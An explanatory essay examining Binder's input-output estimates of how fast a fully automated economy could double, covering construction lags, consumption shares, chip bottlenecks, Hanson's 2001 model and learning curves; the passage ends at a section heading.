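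The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into tables. The newest detailed tables cover 2017 and 402 industries. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, give the dollars of electricity, ore and machining that went into each dollar of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

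In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts that sets out the full model, Binder starts from the fact that every dollar of output has to go somewhere. Ignoring foreign trade, he writes the balance for all industries at once as

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B*(d*x*/d*t*) + *c*

Here *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output. *A* is a table of the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. *D* is a table of the equipment that each industry has to replace every year because of wear. *B* is a table of the equipment and buildings that each industry has to own per dollar of yearly output. Since d*x*/d*t* is how fast each industry's output is growing, *B*(d*x*/d*t*) is the new capital that growth requires. The last term, *c*, is what households consume.

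To find the maximum growth rate, Binder sets consumption to zero and looks for a mix of industries in which every industry grows at the same rate *g*. Then d*x*/d*t* is *gx*, and the balance becomes

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*

where *I* is the table that leaves *x* unchanged. The left side is what remains of each product after the economy has covered its materials and its wear. The right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. For most mixes, no value of *g* makes the two sides equal in every industry. A value that does is called an eigenvalue, and the mix that goes with it is an eigenvector. By a theorem of the mathematicians Perron and Frobenius, only one such mix has positive output everywhere, and its *g* is the fastest steady rate the economy can sustain.

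Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate. QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* presents the original 1937 version, in which each period's inputs must come from the previous period's output. Von Neumann assumed that the economy produces every good it uses, which amounts to full closure. He proved that a single number can serve as both the economy's growth factor and its interest factor. An economy that can double its machines in a year would therefore roughly double investors' money in that year, giving them a strong reason to keep reinvesting.

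#### An example with two industries

An economy with only two industries shows how the calculation works. The materials industry supplies things like steel and electricity, and the machine industry makes all the equipment that both industries use. The figures in this example are invented.

| For each $1 of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
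| Machines it must own | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Machines worn out each year (10%) | $0.20 | $0.10 |

Suppose the machine industry makes $100 of machines a year and uses up $40 of materials. The materials industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it has to make $50 to supply that $40. Each dollar of yearly output takes $2 of machines in the materials industry and $1 in the machine industry, so together they need 2 × 50 + 1 × 100 = $200 of machines. Wear destroys $20 of these a year, so the $100 of new machines adds $80 to the stock. The stock therefore grows by 80 / 200, or 40%, a year and doubles in 0.69 / 0.40, or about 1.7 years.

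The growth rate depends heavily on the mix of materials and machines produced. If the same $200 of machines were arranged to make $75 of materials and $50 of machines, replacing worn-out machines would still take $20, leaving only $30 for growth. The growth rate would be 15%, and more than half of the materials would pile up unused.

The simpler method, dividing capital by value added, works if the figures cover the whole supply chain and the industries are already in the right proportions. Figures for manufacturing alone meet neither condition. In the example, the machine industry by itself adds $60 of value with $100 of machines, which after wear suggests growth of 50% a year and a doubling time of 1.4 years. That is too fast because it leaves out the machines in the materials industry. The two industries together add $100 of value with $200 of machines, which after wear gives the correct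 growth rate of 40%.

#### From two industries to 398

Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries. The capital tables are less detailed than the purchase tables and cover only about 70 broader groups, so he assumes each industry uses as much capital per dollar of output as its group. He then splits the capital into about 60 kinds, from metalworking machines to warehouses, and assigns each kind to the industry that makes it. He adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants, which factories use but do not own. This raises the capital that has to reproduce itself from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

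The method assumes that doubling every input doubles every output. It also leaves out trade, so it assumes that goods America now imports, including many electronic parts, are made at home by the methods of the corresponding American industry. Those methods may be a poor guide to the equipment needed to make the imported goods.

### Putting a price on robots and computers

An automated economy has to build, replace and power its robots and computers, so it would grow more slowly than if labour were free. Binder models this by adding robots and computers as two industries and making every other industry buy from them in proportion to its wage bill.

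For robots, he assumes that a $30,000 body running around the clock replaces about four full-time workers who each cost $70,000 a year, so replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes roughly ten cents' worth of robot. No accounts exist for a mass-market robot industry, so he constructs them from existing industries, modelling 40% of its purchases on machinery, 30% on electronics, 20% on motor vehicles and 10% on electrical equipment. He assumes its factories resemble car plants.

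The cost of computing is harder to estimate. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that a thousand trillion calculations a second may be enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips does about 30 times as many and costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Because it can run all year and people work about 2,000 hours, one server could replace about 130 workers. Replacing each dollar of yearly wages would then take about five cents' worth of data centre.

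American manufacturers already own about $4.30 of capital for each dollar they pay their employees, so 15 cents more makes little difference. At current operating hours, it lowers the growth rate from 0.61 a year with free labour to 0.56, and raises the doubling time from 1.1 to 1.2 years.

Binder also tests a pessimistic case in which robots and computing both cost ten times as much. The growth rate falls to 0.33 at current hours, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. He wrote in an article for a general audience that a tenfold increase in these costs would not change the growth rate significantly. That is too strong, because such an increase cuts the rate by about 40%, but he is right that the economy would still grow many times faster than it does today.

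The tenfold case does not cover all the uncertainty, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000. If AI workers needed a hundred times more computing than Binder's central figure, each dollar of wages would require about $5 of data centre, more than all the capital that manufacturers now own per dollar of pay. Growth would then depend mainly on how fast the economy could build chips and data centres. This is less likely given that AI systems already do some kinds of office work cheaply, but that is not evidence about the cost of controlling a robot in a mine.

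### How many hours the machines run

A factory that runs for more hours a week gets more output from the same capital. Binder calculates the growth rate at four levels of use, mostly with data from a Census Bureau survey of plant capacity. "Current" is how plants operate now. "Full production" means no machine stands idle during existing shifts. "Emergency" is round-the-clock work of the kind that wartime governments ask for, with normal stops for maintenance and cooling. The last level is a theoretical maximum, in which every plant, mine and building site works all 168 hours of every week.

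Each row of the table adds one more cost to those above it. The figures are growth rates per year.

| Costs included | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays before new capital is useful | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
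| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two right-hand columns, because robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people, but machines would still wear out and need time to cool down. With delays and costlier mining, that gives a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or a doubling time of 14 to 9 months. The slower end is easier to defend. Mines now work about 46 hours a week and construction crews about 40, so the maximum would require building sites to get more than four times as much use out of their equipment, in all weather.

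The gain from longer hours also depends on how machines wear out. Binder follows the official statistics, in which a machine loses value each year however many hours it runs. In the two-industry example, running every machine twice as long would halve the machines needed, to $100, and the yearly wear, to $10, so growth would rise from 40% to 90%. If wear depended on use instead, it would stay at $20 and growth would rise only to 80%. In the full model, Binder finds that making wear depend on use would lower the growth rate by about 2.5 percentage points at emergency hours and about 9 points at the maximum, which is too little to alter the conclusion in either case.

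His figures can also be used to test Davidson and Hadshar's claim that running day and night would make up for the cost of robots. Moving from current to emergency hours raises the free-labour growth rate by about 40%, rather than tripling it, because many factories already work more than one shift. If output rose by 40%, the gain would cover robot costs of up to about 29% of value added. Wages are now 47% of value added, so the claim holds as long as robots cost less than about 60% of the wages they replace. On Binder's central figures, they would cost far less.

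The rate of 0.59 is based on an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, and on twice the capital for mining, to cover poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replaces the two averages with a separate delay for each industry, which raises the rate before mining costs from 0.63 to 0.68.

### When people consume part of the output

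An economy grows at its maximum rate only if it reinvests everything, which no society does. In the two-industry example, $80 of machines were left over each year for growth. If households took $40 of that as cars and washing machines, growth would halve to 20% a year and the doubling time would rise from 1.7 to 3.5 years.

To choose a realistic share, Binder uses a formula that economists credit to Frank Ramsey:

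growth rate = (maximum growth rate − ρ) / η

ρ is how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait, partly because they might never get it. η is how strongly they dislike having little now and a lot later. If they expect to be rich soon, a higher η makes them consume more now. Published estimates of η run from about 1 to 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35.

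Binder's last row matches an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 10% a year. The economy would then double in about 26 months at emergency hours and about 15 months at the theoretical maximum. A ρ of 10% is high, though Binder says that rapid growth driven by AI could be dangerous enough to justify a high rate, since people who fear a catastrophe have less reason to save. With a ρ of 1%, the doubling time at emergency hours would fall from 26 months to about 21. With a ρ of 1% and an η of 2, it would be about 29 months.

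He has also published a simpler estimate, that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That estimate leaves out the delays and costlier mining, so it starts from a growth rate of about 0.83 per year if all output is reinvested. Including them lowers the rate to 0.59, and reinvesting half the output then gives a doubling time of about 28 months.

Binder thinks competition would make real economies save more than the formula implies. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting all their output, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. The argument is plausible for rival states and for firms competing for a market, but weaker for a democracy whose voters have lost their jobs and want a share of the output now.

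Even at half the maximum, consumption need not stay low for long, because the flow of goods to people would double as often as the economy did.

### The same calculation for other countries

The American accounts might happen to favour fast growth, so Binder repeated the free-labour calculation, at current hours, for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. For these he had only 45 industries per country and a different set of capital statistics.

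| Country | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| Japan | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Greece | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| United States | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| Netherlands | 0.64 | 1.1 |
| France | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Average of 16 countries | 0.54 | 1.3 |

The average leaves out Ireland, where multinational companies report profits from factories elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital statistics look faulty. Both came out faster than the other countries. The figure for the United States is 0.54 here and 0.61 in the detailed tables, so Binder thinks finer data would raise the other countries' figures too.

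Oddly, Greece ranks ahead of Germany and Japan, which make much of the world's industrial machinery. Differences in how national statisticians value old buildings and machines may explain more of the spread than differences in industry do. The check is still useful because 16 sets of accounts, compiled by different statistical offices, all give doubling times between one and two years. But the check repeats the same method and assumptions. The 18 countries also exclude China, which made most of the humanoid robots shipped in 2026.

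### Hanson's estimate from 2001

The economist Robin Hanson calculated in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) that the world economy would double every 18 months, instead of every 16 years, once machines could do people's jobs. This is close to Binder's figure, but the reasons are quite different.

Hanson used a standard growth model with four ingredients, namely human labour, computers, all other capital, and general technology. He assigned 25% of output to labour, 2% to computers and 50% to other capital, and let general technology improve by 1% a year. Computer prices halved every two years, a fall of about 35% a year. When machines take over all jobs, labour's 25% joins the computers' 2%, and the growth rate becomes

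(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.27) = about 0.45 a year

The top of the fraction is the yearly improvement in technology. The bottom is small because machines and other capital can now both accumulate, and dividing by it magnifies the improvement more than four times. If a fifth of labour's share stayed with jobs that only people could do, the doubling time would be 27 months. The result is very sensitive to the shares, and when Hanson raised them by a fifth, the doubling time fell below six months.

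Without the fall in computer prices, the same formula gives 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3% a year, which is the rate Hanson calculated for an economy without intelligent machines. So in his model, automation speeds up growth only because computers keep getting cheaper. Binder's tables imply that doubling all inputs doubles output, so Binder gets fast growth without technical progress. Hanson's shares add up to 77%, so doubling all inputs multiplies output by only 1.7. He chose this to rule out runaway growth and keep his estimate cautious.

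Binder's assumption is more natural for factories, as Davidson and MacAskill argued. It would fail if two identical plants had to share something that could not be copied, such as a riverside site or a rich ore deposit. But Hanson left out wear and delays, which would slow growth in his model.

Hanson also cited his own projection from long-run economic history. Its median date for a switch to a doubling time of one to two years was about 2025, with large uncertainties, but no such switch has happened.

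### What the agreement is worth

These estimates mostly fall between half a year and three years, but they are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison of capital with value added, and both their estimate and Binder's use the accounts of the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The payback calculations depend on the future price of a robot, which nobody knows. Hanson's figure is similar because of a trend in computer prices that Binder does not use.

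The agreement between the methods is good evidence that industrial equipment produces roughly half its own value every year. For a fully automated industry to take 20 years to double, it would have to grow at only about 3.5% a year, which would require the official figures for capital or output to be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Any of the costs considered so far might lengthen the doubling time from one year to two or three. The agreement is much weaker evidence for any particular figure within that range, because assumptions about operating hours, robot prices and saving rates change the result more than the choice of method does.

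The calculation is not evidence that full automation will happen, because every estimate assumes it. Binder accepts this. He argues that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not arrive, which may be correct but is a prediction about technology, not economics. One person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The estimates need somewhat less than full automation, because they depend mainly on automating mining, utilities, construction and manufacturing. Doctors, lawyers and babysitters could all keep their jobs without changing the result.

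Every figure from the input-output model is also for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% in the United States today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, about sixteen times its present share.

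## Building delays and the change from today's economy

Other heavy industries would have to expand almost as much to reach that mix. Primary metals, such as steel and aluminium, make up 0.6% of American output today and 6.7% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Electronics would rise from 1.1% to 6.4%. These shares are in today's dollars and prices would shift, so they are only a rough guide. But most of what Americans now produce is services and consumer goods, which can't be used to build factories, so a newly automated economy would start well below its maximum growth rate.

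The two-industry example shows why the change takes time. Its fastest-growing mix had $100 of machines in the machine industry. If that industry started with only $10 and put all its output back into itself, it would take 2.6 years to reach $100. Each dollar of machines makes another dollar's worth a year and loses 10 cents to wear, so the industry would grow by 90% a year and double in about nine months. In practice it would take longer to reach $100, because some of its output would have to replace worn-out machines in the materials industry.

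### How construction lags slow growth

A construction lag is the delay between spending resources on a factory or machine and its first useful output. Let *s* be the growth rate an economy would have without any lag, and *L* the lag in years. The capital that starts work today is what the economy could afford *L* years ago, when it was smaller. At a growth rate of *g*, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−*gL*), so

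*g* = *s* × exp(−*gL*)

Because *g* appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. Suppose *s* is 0.8 a year and *L* is half a year. A first guess of 0.8 for *g* gives 0.54 on the right-hand side. Putting 0.54 back in gives 0.61, and after a few more rounds the answer settles at 0.59. The delay therefore raises the doubling time from 10 months to 14.

The table gives the doubling time in months for three values of *s*.

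| Construction lag | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 1.6 | *s* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Half a year | 14 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Two years | 22 | 15 | 8 |
| Five years | 35 | 26 | 15 |

If factories become ten times as productive, an economy with no building lag doubles ten times as fast, but one with a five-year lag doubles only a little more than twice as fast. Long lags therefore almost entirely determine how fast an economy grows, and better machines help much less than faster building.

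In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies separate lags to buildings and equipment, which have about equal weight in the fastest-growing economy. At emergency hours, the growth rate is 0.79 a year without lags. With a half-year lag for both, it falls to 0.58, almost exactly what the simple equation gives. With a two-year lag for buildings and a half-year lag for equipment, it is 0.46, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

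#### How long building takes

The lag is usually shorter than the building time, because builders spend the money gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials are bought six months before they become useful and the last ones just before, so the average lag is about three months. Most factories take one to two years to build, which implies a lag of six to twelve months. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish buildings in three to six months, but his central estimate doesn't depend on faster construction. It uses a six-month lag for buildings, which corresponds to an ordinary building time of a year.

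His example of the best current practice is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which he says took 168 days to build. Denain and Rivière give eight months, probably because they count until the first trial cars. If Tesla spent evenly over the 168 days and then took another two and a half months to get the line working, the average dollar was spent about five months before the line worked. Halving the eight months would give only four. The rule of half therefore understates the lag at plants that take a long time to get working after construction ends.

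Some steps are hard to hurry even with unlimited labour. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip plant has to run for a while before its engineers can reduce the share of faulty chips. Standard machines arrive within weeks, but specialised ones can take more than a year.

Much of the wait for specialised equipment is time spent in a queue. Makers of power transformers need about three months to build one, but customers wait years because order books are full. Binder leaves such queues out of his lags because they come from a shortage of capacity. Leaving them out is reasonable for an economy that has already built enough transformer plants. In an economy that had only just begun to expand, new orders would join the existing queues and make them longer.

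Owners would have far more reason to build quickly than they do now. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of a factory. In an economy that grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, money invested elsewhere would grow about fivefold in those two years.

### Starting an automated sector from nothing

Binder also gives a simple formula for the start of the process. Imagine an automated sector that begins with no capital at all. It reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*, while outside investors add a fixed share *f* of national income each year. After *t* years, its capital equals *f*(exp(*gt*) − 1)/*g* times national income. If each dollar of yearly output needs *v* dollars of capital, the sector matches the old economy when its capital reaches *v* times national income. That happens after

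*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*f*) years

Americans spend about 13% of national income on buildings, equipment and houses, and Binder takes this as the most that investors could divert. If investors diverted all of it, with *v* at 3 (roughly the American figure) and *g* at 0.6, the automated sector would match the old economy after about four and a half years. If they diverted only 0.1% of national income, or around $30 billion a year, it would take about twelve and a half years.

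A 130-fold cut in outside investment therefore adds only eight years. Once *f* is small, halving it delays the result by about one doubling time, which is 14 months here. The growth rate matters more. If *g* were 0.3, the two cases would take about 7 and 23 years.

The 13% is a very generous upper limit. Much of that spending replaces things that have worn out, and if investors diverted all of it, nobody would build a house or repair an ordinary factory for years. The formula also treats capital as interchangeable, but a firm that builds houses can't start making machine tools just because an investor offers to pay for them.

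### Simulating the change industry by industry

Binder deals with the second problem by simulating 71 American industries separately. A computer program searches for the fastest path from today's economy to the fastest-growing mix of industries. At each moment it sets how much each industry produces and how much new capital it receives. The program can leave capacity idle, but no industry can produce more than its capacity allows. Investment can't exceed the output left after supplying materials, replacing worn-out capital and meeting consumption.

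Households keep consuming exactly what they do today, and existing foreign trade continues unchanged. American industry has to make all the extra machinery itself.

The program needs a goal, but the choice of goal makes little difference over a long period. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in twenty years would do best to build up machinery, metals and construction first, let the economy grow at its maximum rate, and switch to shoe factories near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey will similarly go out of the way to reach a motorway.

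In the simulation, the output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, because America makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. That is very fast for whole industries, comparable to the quickest wartime expansions that Denain and Rivière collected. Construction grows somewhat more slowly than machinery.

Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is less slack to redirect, and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder measures the economy's overall size by its utilities, since every industry needs energy. The table shows how many years utilities' output takes to grow, not counting construction delays.

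| Growth in utilities output | Free labour, current hours | Robots and computing, current hours | Robots and computing, emergency hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The cost of robots and computing hardly affects the timing, but longer operating hours nearly halve the wait. At emergency hours the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the mix of industries is nearly right, and the economy doubles about once a year.

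#### Adding lags and consumption

Construction delays slow every industry. Binder assumes half a year for construction and about five weeks for equipment, an average of perhaps 0.3 to 0.5 years. At emergency hours, these delays lengthen the first doubling of utilities from 2.4 years to about four.

He then lets consumption grow with the economy by limiting the share of output that is invested, while ensuring that nobody consumes less than today. The next table shows how many years utilities output takes to double and, in brackets, to quadruple.

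| Most of output that can be invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

Binder concludes that the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. This assumes that people save more than they do now. If only a fifth of output went into investment, the doubling would take nearly six years even without a lag. Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't shorten it, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster.

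Consumption can't rise in the first months without delaying the build-out. Several industries already send all their spare output to households, so they would have to build new capacity before they could supply more. In one version, Binder lets consumption grow steadily after a year's pause. The first doubling then takes 3.2 years instead of 2.4.

Scrapping existing buildings and machines for reuse would save little time. America has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other lasting assets, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. People are using most of these, and blocks of flats would not work well as factories. Even if builders could recover everything they tore down at full value, utilities would double only a few months sooner.

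#### Robots, prices and workers

If factories run at emergency hours, the number of robots rises from almost nothing to more than 20 million after about four years and to hundreds of millions after eight. At Binder's assumed price of $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, about 2% of the value of the buildings and equipment that American businesses own. This is why robots limit growth in the simulation less than energy and raw materials do.

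Binder checks this against Denain and Rivière's estimates. By his reading, they found it plausible that 5 to 15 million humanoids a year could be produced in 2030 after a jump in demand. At that rate, reaching 20 million robots by the fourth year looks optimistic but not absurd. Binder acknowledges that the first robot factories would need some extra time to open.

During these years, investors would bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first. Idle factories would restart because their products sold for more, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Households could feel worse off in the early years of an industrial explosion even if, as in the simulation, their total consumption stayed the same.

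#### What could make the change slower or faster

The simulation probably makes the start too easy. Full automation is available from the first day, and investment is planned with exact information about what every industry will need years ahead. Real investors would build too many of some plants and too few of others, and the first automated construction crews would be slower than later ones.

Other simplifications make the change look slower. By the time AI can automate everything, companies may already have moved much of the economy towards automation and machinery. The United States could also import machine tools, at least until other countries wanted them for the same purpose. A country that starts with more heavy industry would have less to change. China makes more than half of the world's steel, so it would probably complete the first doubling sooner than the United States.

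### Whether chip plants would hold everything back

Chip plants may be the hardest capacity to add quickly. A reader of Binder's first post in the series thought doubling production of the most advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and doubling it every year with current technology could be tricky. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but thought the obstacle deserved proper analysis.

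Binder replied that chips are a small share of the physical capital an automated economy needs, even with pessimistic assumptions about their cost. If chip plants take a long time to build, the economy can make up for it by building more of them.

For example, suppose chip plants take two years to build and the economy grows at 0.59 a year. A plant started today has to serve an economy 3.3 times as large, so builders must start 3.3 times as much capacity as today's demand would justify. If chip plants were 2% of all capital, the lag would in effect raise their share to between 6% and 7%, which an economy could sustain.

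The reader answered that it depends on whether much higher spending can make up for long lead times in such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder's argument is stronger for later doublings, because builders would have had time to start the extra plants. Chips seem more likely to limit growth at the beginning. If a new plant takes two years to produce chips, the chips for those two years have to come from existing or nearly finished plants, however much money investors offer.

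Evidence from present-day projects supports the concern that building delays could slow progress. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an AI company can rent less than $30 million worth of computing almost at once. Buying tens of thousands of chips involves long negotiations and delivery times. Going further requires new data centres and more chip plants, which take several years to complete. People run these projects under ordinary commercial conditions, and AI-directed crews might finish them faster. But much of the delay at a chip plant comes after construction, when engineers install and adjust the machines.

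Another reader suggested that the shortage might be limited to the most advanced chips. These need extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on silicon. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all of the machines that do this. Older chips don't need these machines, and the companies that make them could expand more easily. Motor controllers and many sensors can use older chips, so a shortage of the newest ones would mainly affect the AI that controls the robots.

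#### What broad industry groups can hide

Binder told the first reader that he doubted chips would be a bottleneck but had not looked into it in detail, and that his tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The 71-industry simulation groups chip plants with factories that assemble computers and other electronics, so it can expand chip production as easily as laptop assembly. The more detailed tables have a separate entry for chips, but that entry uses the average capital figure for all electronics. Chip plants are unusually expensive for what they produce, so the average probably understates the capital they need.

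The same problem affects the machines that chip plants buy. Lithography machines are part of the machinery industry, whose output doubles within months in the simulation. The program treats a lithography machine, which depends on a handful of specialised suppliers, like a lathe, which many firms can make. Power transformers are also part of a broad group, although buyers already wait years for them. Splitting the groups more finely would not by itself slow the simulated growth. Binder's 398-industry tables give a faster maximum rate than the 71-industry ones, 0.79 a year against 0.71 at emergency hours. To reveal a shortage of chip plants or transformers, the finer groups would also need their own figures for capital and building time.

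The effect of a chip shortage would depend on how much computing each robot needs. Binder's central estimate is that one server with eight AI chips can run about 30 robots at once. At that rate, the 20 million robots of the fourth year would need about 670,000 servers, or just over five million chips. AI companies already buy chips by the million, so they could divert enough from other uses to run the first robots while new plants were being built.

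If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing as estimated, the same fleet would need more than 500 million chips, and chip plants would limit growth for years. djbinder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher would be a strong drag on growth, but expects the problem to be short-lived because the cost of running AI keeps falling. Better software would help more than better factories, because it reduces the number of chips each robot needs without requiring new plants.

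## How short the doubling time could become

Cheaper computing is one of several ways an automated economy could double in less than a year. Binder calls his one-year estimate conservative because it assumes American production methods from 2017, which firms designed around human workers paid human wages. Some possible gains come from methods factories have already used. Others depend on learning curves, solar equipment that nobody has built, or machines the size of living cells. The evidence for these gains gets weaker in roughly that order.

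### Known methods, rearranged for cheap labour

The best-supported gain comes from removing things that only people need. Binder goes through the input-output tables and cuts out office buildings, payroll services, most of the cost of management, and the lunches a mining company buys for its staff. He reduces other capital, such as trucks with driver's cabs and factories with locker rooms, by a uniform 10%. That figure is a rough guess, but it matters less than removing the offices, which is the largest saving. With construction delays included, the growth rate rises from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, and the doubling time falls from 12 months to about nine and a half.

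Binder estimates that better management by AI would raise output from the same inputs by only a little over 10%. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes more than 40% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder credits AI with closing only about a third of that gap, because the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. He also assumes that half of the gain saves labour, which an automated economy has in abundance. Davidson and Hadshar thought abundant AI labour could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, so Binder's smaller figure is a reason to doubt the upper end of their range.

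Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. A machine's yearly cost is roughly its price times the sum of the interest rate and the share of its value it loses each year. If one machine costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one costs $60,000 and lasts five, and each loses value evenly over its life, the flimsier one has the lower yearly cost when the interest rate is above about 22%.

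| Return available elsewhere | Durable machine, yearly cost | Flimsy machine, yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $8,300 | $15,000 |
| 80% a year | $83,300 | $60,000 |

The durable machine is the better buy at today's interest rates, but the flimsy one would be better in an economy that could earn 80% a year on its capital. That economy would grow about a billionfold during the durable machine's 30 years of work. The principle is sound, but the size of the gain is a guess, because Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates.

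#### Going back to 1947

Cheap labour also changes which production methods are worth using. Suppose a modern steel mill costs $10 million and employs five people, while an older design with the same output costs $5 million and employs 50. At $70,000 a worker, the older mill's extra wages come to over $3 million a year, far more than the annual saving from its cheaper machinery. But on Binder's central figures, robots and computers replace each worker for about $10,500 of capital. The modern mill then ties up $10.05 million and the older one $5.5 million, so an economy growing as fast as possible would build the older one.

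Binder used American input-output tables, which go back to 1947, to calculate how fast past economies could have grown if labour had been free. This maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Over those seven decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed to make each tonne of steel. The capital needed per tonne limits growth in an economy that makes its own workers.

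He then had a computer program choose the cheapest method for each product from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across the decades. Each method uses inputs from its own year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter uses 1972 construction and legal services. The exceptions are robots and computers, which always come from 2017. The program takes most heavy industrial goods from the oldest tables and most machinery from 1987.

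| Changes included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 |
| No offices or other human facilities | 0.88 | 9 |
| The same, with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6 |
| No human facilities, with older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, better management, cheaper equipment, no human facilities | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 |

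Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He doubts that any method people have already used could push the rate much higher. The 1.12 row is the most persuasive of the faster ones, because it compares goods by the tonne or the kilowatt-hour and uses plants that actually operated. The last row compares goods by inflation-adjusted sales, which is a poor way to tell whether a 1987 machine does the job of a 2017 one.

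However, the old methods had drawbacks that the tables do not show. Some of the capital that industry has added since 1947 cleans smoke and waste water, and an economy that went without it would have to accept the pollution. Measuring steel output in tonnes also misses improvements in the steel's quality.

All the rates in the table assume that AI removes permit delays and builds as fast as the best present-day projects, and that the economy reinvests all its output. If it reinvested only half, a doubling time of four to eight months would become roughly eight to sixteen months.

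### Learning curves

Goods also tend to get cheaper to make as factories produce more of them. The engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. Forethought gives the same figure for the price of solar panels. A cost that falls by 20% per doubling halves after about three doublings, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51. The cost of Ford's Model T fell by about 15% per doubling, so it took more than four doublings to halve. But nuclear power stations in the United States became more expensive as companies built more of them.

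*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, but at a different rate for each technology. Davidson and Hadshar infer from cost curves like these that growth would speed up after the stock of robots had doubled one to five times.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time, in line with a 20% fall in cost. The doublings then take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on. This infinite series sums to 12 / 0.2, or 60 months, so the economy would double infinitely many times within five years. That is impossible, so something must stop the trend first. Construction delays are a likely candidate, since a six-month lag would keep the doubling time above three months even if factories became ten times as productive.

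#### Output or the calendar?

It is also unclear whether making more of something causes its cost to fall. Output usually grows at a steady rate, so a cost that falls with every doubling of output also falls steadily with time, and total output and time explain past costs almost equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that forecasts based on total output were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time, and that when one was badly wrong the other usually was too.

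Solar capacity has doubled about every two years at times of high demand, so a 20% fall in cost per doubling looks the same as an 11% fall per year. If capacity began to double every year, costs would fall 20% a year under the first rule but still 11% under the second. Some of the fall surely comes from research done elsewhere, which building more factories would not speed up. AI might speed up that research, but the gain would then come from AI rather than from increased production, so the learning curve can't be used to estimate it.

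#### Which goods have the most to learn

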